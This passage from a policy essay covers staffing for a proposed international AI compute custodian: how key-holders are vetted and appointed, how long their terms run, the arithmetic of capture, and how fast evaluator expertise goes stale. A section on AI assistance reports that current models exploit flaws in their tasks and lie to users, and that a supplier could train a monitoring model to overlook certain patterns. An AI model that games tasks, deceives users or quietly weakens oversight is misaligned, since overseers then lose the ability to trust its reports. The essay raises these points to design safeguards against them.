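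A custodian would find vetting harder than a European centre would. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI companies outside the US government's classified programmes could build their own clearance-like systems, and a custodian would probably have to do the same. If it relied on American or Chinese clearances, the government issuing them could veto appointments by refusing to clear people. This risk is real, as the US government ran a loyalty programme for its citizens in international organisations until 1986.

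#### Shared control of chips

Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and later work on licences for chips describe which organisations might hold the keys. It remains an open question how an organisation would choose the person who signs and how long that person would serve. Ansari found that the hardware isn't ready either, which may be why few researchers have considered staffing.

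The staffing rules may be needed soon. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's proposal that the United States and China set up an initial agency by 2028, and warns that companies might capture any such institution. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also argue that an agency is needed urgently. A body that opened in 2028 would have to settle its staff rules next year.

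### What does each job need?

The number of cases affects how quickly staff gain experience. Belfield expects regulators to deal with five to ten very large companies, and says the few companies capable of frontier training runs each do only one or two a year. A custodian that ruled only on those runs would therefore decide 5 to 20 cases a year, and a key-holder would see 35 to 140 in seven years. A threshold as low as 10²² FLOP would bring in far more cases. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 leading chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in a week.

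| Job | What it needs most | Suggested length of service |
|---|---|---|
| Key-holder | Judgement and independence | One term of about 12 years, not renewable |
| Model evaluator | Current knowledge of AI | About four years, or longer with time set aside to keep up |
| Hardware engineer | Knowledge of the chips in use | About seven years |
| Inspector | Memory of past cases | A career, with a new set of companies every year or two |
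| Security staff | Trustworthiness and secrecy | A career |
| Lawyers and administrators | Knowledge of rules and precedents | A career |

Inspectors have two tasks. The first is to count chips, which people can learn to do in weeks. Under the draft treaty, countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so an inspector could check serial numbers against a list, much as a nuclear inspector counts centrifuges. The second is to judge what the chips are doing and what the resulting model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of a centrifuge count or an isotope measurement. With less to measure, inspectors have to rely more on having seen how honest operations look and how dishonest ones have tried to imitate them. If only a few companies attempt deception in a decade,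 most inspectors on seven-year contracts will never see a case.

Security staff also need long service, because turnover increases the number of people who know the custodian's secrets. Suppose ten people at a time know how the custodian protects its keys. If each stays seven years, about 46 people will have learned the secret after 25 years (the first ten plus 36 replacements), compared with about 20 if each stays 25 years. Former staff will live in many countries, where the custodian cannot watch or punish them. A career service would also have less vetting to do, although it would need to repeat the checks, because a person who was trustworthy at 30 may have debts at 45.

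Lawyers and administrators are much easier to replace than technical experts, but forcing them out would achieve little. If they stayed for years, they would know the precedents better than the key-holders they advise, and could gain influence over decisions that are not theirs to make. Publishing decisions internally with reasons would weaken that influence more easily than rotation.

Key-holders need to know enough to question an evaluator but need not be able to do the evaluator's job. Their judgement should improve with each case, which is a reason to avoid short terms. They also have the most valuable power in the organisation, and the length of their terms affects how a state or company could gain control of it.

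### An example with nine key-holders

Suppose a training run may go ahead if five of nine key-holders agree. Each serves a single seven-year term, and their starting dates are evenly spaced, so about 1.3 seats (9 ÷ 7) open each year. A state that controlled every appointment could fill five seats in 3.9 years, or about one term of an American president. With 25-year terms, only 0.36 seats would open each year and the state would need 13.9 years, which is longer than most governments could keep control of the appointments.

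Long terms give outsiders more time to win over the people in post. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 3 per cent chance each year of winning over any key-holder who is still independent, and that the key-holder then favours the company until leaving. The chance that the company has won over a key-holder after *t* years in post is then 1 − 0.97ᵗ. Averaging this over the nine seats gives the last two columns of the table.

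| Length of term | Years to fill five seats, if a state controls all appointments | Average number of key-holders won over | Chance that five or more are won over at a given time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 3.9 | 0.9 | under 0.1% |
| 12 years | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 25 years | 13.9 | 2.7 | 8% |

Rotation therefore protects the custodian against the capture of sitting key-holders but makes capture through appointments faster. On these figures, a 12-year term is a reasonable compromise because it nearly doubles the time a state needs to capture the custodian through appointments, while the chance that a company holds a majority stays below 1 per cent.

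The calculation favours short terms in one respect, because it assumes the same 3 per cent yearly risk for every key-holder, whatever the length of their term. If having to find another job raised the yearly risk for people on short terms to about 10 per cent, a seven-year term would produce as many captured key-holders as a 25-year term at 3 per cent. Appointing people in their fifties to 12-year terms would help, since most would retire afterwards and the custodian could pay them a pension on condition that they took no job in the industry.

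#### Nationality limits

A rule that no two key-holders may have the same nationality would stop a state from filling five seats with its own citizens. This would make capture harder to carry out and easier for other governments to notice. But the state could still choose foreigners who depend on it, and if it found enough of them, filling the five seats would take 3.9 years under seven-year terms, the same as without the rule.

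The custodian would also need to limit how many of its staff it recruits from any one employer, because nine people from nine countries could all have come from the same AI company.

#### Who appoints

Dividing the power to appoint does more to prevent one state from gaining control. Suppose that three bodies each choose three key-holders. These might be an assembly of all member states, a smaller council and a scientific commission, since the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* already envisages a separate political council and scientific commission. A state that controlled one body would never hold more than three seats. If it controlled two, it could reach five seats, but this would take 5.8 years with seven-year terms, 10 years with 12-year terms and 20.8 years with 25-year terms.

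If a run needs the consent of five or six of the nine key-holders, no single body's three appointees can approve or block it on their own. If it needed seven, one body's three appointees could block every application.

An appointing body could still leave its seats empty, which would make it easier for the remaining key-holders to block a decision. Letting key-holders stay on until their successors arrive would prevent this, but it would also let a body that liked its current appointees keep them longer by delaying their replacement.

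The International Court of Justice combines several of these rules. Its 15 judges serve nine-year terms, five seats come up for election every three years, and no two judges may have the same nationality. A candidate needs a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council. But judges can stand for re-election, which gives governments influence over them towards the end of a term, so a custodian should not allow re-election.

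This arithmetic does not matter if someone can dismiss key-holders at will, because a state that controlled dismissals and appointments could replace five of them in a week. Removal should require proof of misconduct before an independent tribunal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the selection of the Board of Governors and the Director General as the most consequential part of the IAEA's governance. Selection must be even more consequential in a body whose staff make the final decision.

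### How fast does AI expertise go out of date?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch had by then corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

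An evaluator who joined a custodian in July 2025 and used this test as a main tool would have needed a new one after 14 months. A seven-year contract is six times as long. If tests kept going out of date at that rate, the evaluator would have to keep designing new ones for abilities that no model had when they were hired.

But the score measures how fast the models improve, not how fast people's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who can design a good test in 2026 may well be able to design another in 2030. Knowledge of how companies currently train models probably goes out of date fastest, while knowledge of statistics and experimental design hardly goes out of date. Knowledge of a particular chip stays useful as long as data centres use that chip, often for years after the manufacturer has replaced it with a newer one. A record of how one company disguised a training run may still be useful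 decades later.

The table shows how much of the time a fully competent person would hold the post. I assume that evaluators' knowledge of AI stays current for four years after they join unless they refresh it, that newcomers need six months to learn the custodian's procedures, and that the post stands empty for 38 weeks between holders. In two of the rows, the evaluator spends one day a week on research and training, which I assume is enough to stay current.

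| Evaluator's service | Share of the time with a competent person at work |
|---|---|
| Four years | 74% |
| Seven years, no refreshing | 45% |
| Seven years, one day a week to keep up | 67% |
| 25 years, no refreshing | 14% |
| 25 years, one day a week to keep up | 76% |

Replacing evaluators every four years and giving career staff a day a week to keep up with the field produce almost the same result. The choice depends on whether people can do that from inside a public body. They would need their own computing power for experiments and access to the larger companies' models. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the EU AI Office's plans for obtaining compute remain unclear. Even with good access, a custodian's evaluators would never train a frontier model themselves, and engineers at the companies learn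 some things only by doing that. Rotation therefore looks like the safer choice for at least some evaluators.

This weakens the case for very long technical careers but not for institutional memory. Someone still has to remember why the organisation rejected a particular test in 2027 and which company argued hardest for it.

### Could AI systems do some of the work?

If AI systems can solve research mathematics, a custodian might use them to reduce the number of specialists it needs. The draft treaty would require developers to submit all the code and data for each monitored training run. A team of sixty could not read that much, but an AI system could search it for signs that the run differed from the application. It could also run standard tests on a new model, compare inspection logs and find similar past cases.

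The last of these would help most with rotation. A newcomer who could query a complete archive would depend less on long-serving colleagues. But the archive would contain only what people had written down, and inspectors rarely report a feeling that a site manager was too well prepared.

The best AI models come mainly from the companies the custodian would supervise. A company that supplied the custodian's model could withdraw it, change it or charge more. If the model ran on the company's own computers, the company could see what the inspectors were asking, and perhaps read its rivals' confidential files. It could also train the model to overlook certain patterns, and the custodian might never find out.

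Even if the company is honest, the model may not be reliable. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A custodian exists partly because people cannot yet be sure that advanced AI systems will behave as intended, so it would be odd for it to rely on one such system to decide whether its successor was safe to train.

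If all nine key-holders take advice from the same AI system, a mistake or hidden bias in that system would affect every vote. The threshold of five consents protects the custodian only as long as the key-holders can reach their conclusions separately.

A custodian could reduce these risks by running models whose weights are public on its own computers, where no company could withdraw them or see the questions. It could give the same task to systems from competing companies in different countries and have staff investigate any disagreement. Staff could also recheck a random sample of the systems' work. Sampling usually finds frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If a system wrongly cleared 2 logs out of 100 and an inspector rechecked 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the errors would be 19 per cent.

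AI systems could therefore take over many hours of routine work, but the custodian would still need some of the scarce experts it hoped to do without, because only people who can do the work themselves could tell when a system was wrong. A smaller group of better specialists might be enough, but each of them would be harder to replace. The key-holders who approve runs should remain people in any case, because a tribunal can question and dismiss a person who approved a dangerous run for a bribe.

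### A long-serving core and rotating specialists

The job-by-job comparison suggests a mixed design, with different lengths of stay for different jobs. Suppose the custodian's sixty specialists are 25 inspectors and security staff who stay for 25 years, 15 hardware engineers who stay for seven, and 20 evaluators who stay for four. The inspectors and security staff would then make up 42 per cent of the total, close to the IAEA's informal ceiling for long-term appointments. The custodian would have to replace about eight people a year, compared with about nine if everyone left after seven years.

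The mixed design would also have more fully competent people at work on an average day: about 50 across the sixty posts, compared with 39 if everyone served seven years and 29 if everyone served 25 years without refreshing their knowledge. These figures assume that each post is empty for 38 weeks between holders, that inspectors and security staff need 18 months to learn their jobs and their knowledge then lasts, that engineers need six months and their knowledge lasts seven years, and that evaluators are as described above.

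A career service in which the engineers and evaluators spent a day a week keeping up with their field would also reach about 50, and would have to replace only two or three people a year. The case for rotating specialists therefore depends on doubt that a day a week is enough, and on the hope that some excellent people would join an international organisation for four years but never for life.

CERN has long used a version of this mix. Between 2010 and 2019 it had on average about 2,500 staff, 850 fellows and associates, and more than 10,000 visiting users a year, according to *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (2025). The 2,500 include people on limited contracts, so the permanent core was smaller. CERN's experience is good evidence that a modest staff can support a much larger number of specialists who come and go. It provides almost no evidence about capture,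 because CERN's visitors come to use its equipment and nobody loses a billion-dollar project over a CERN technician's decision.

The main objection to a mixed design is that the core could end up running the organisation, as the IAEA's long-term staff might. Several rules could limit this:

- The staff rules would name the core posts, so that the head of the organisation could not hand out permanence as a favour.
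- Members of the core could not hold keys or sit on the panels that choose key-holders.
- Outsiders and rotating staff could compete for core posts whenever one fell vacant.
- Inspectors would change companies every year or two, and a separate organisation would review a sample of their cases.

If the findings about American bank supervisors apply here, the outside review matters most.

Splitting a small team of hardware engineers into permanent and rotating posts might leave only two permanent people who understood how the locks on the chips worked. If one resigned, the body would lose half of its institutional memory of them. A small team is probably better off entirely on one system, with overlapping contracts.

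Special allowances for the evaluators could also cause resentment, although the inspectors would have job security in return.

A new custodian could not choose its core staff at the start, because it would not yet know who was good. It could hire everyone except the key-holders on fixed terms of three to seven years, staggered so that they did not all leave together, and open the core posts to competition from the third year. Some inspectors would decline to join on those terms. But a mistaken permanent appointment lasts for decades, whereas the OPCW's experience suggests that governments can loosen a limit on service when they need to, even if it takes several years.
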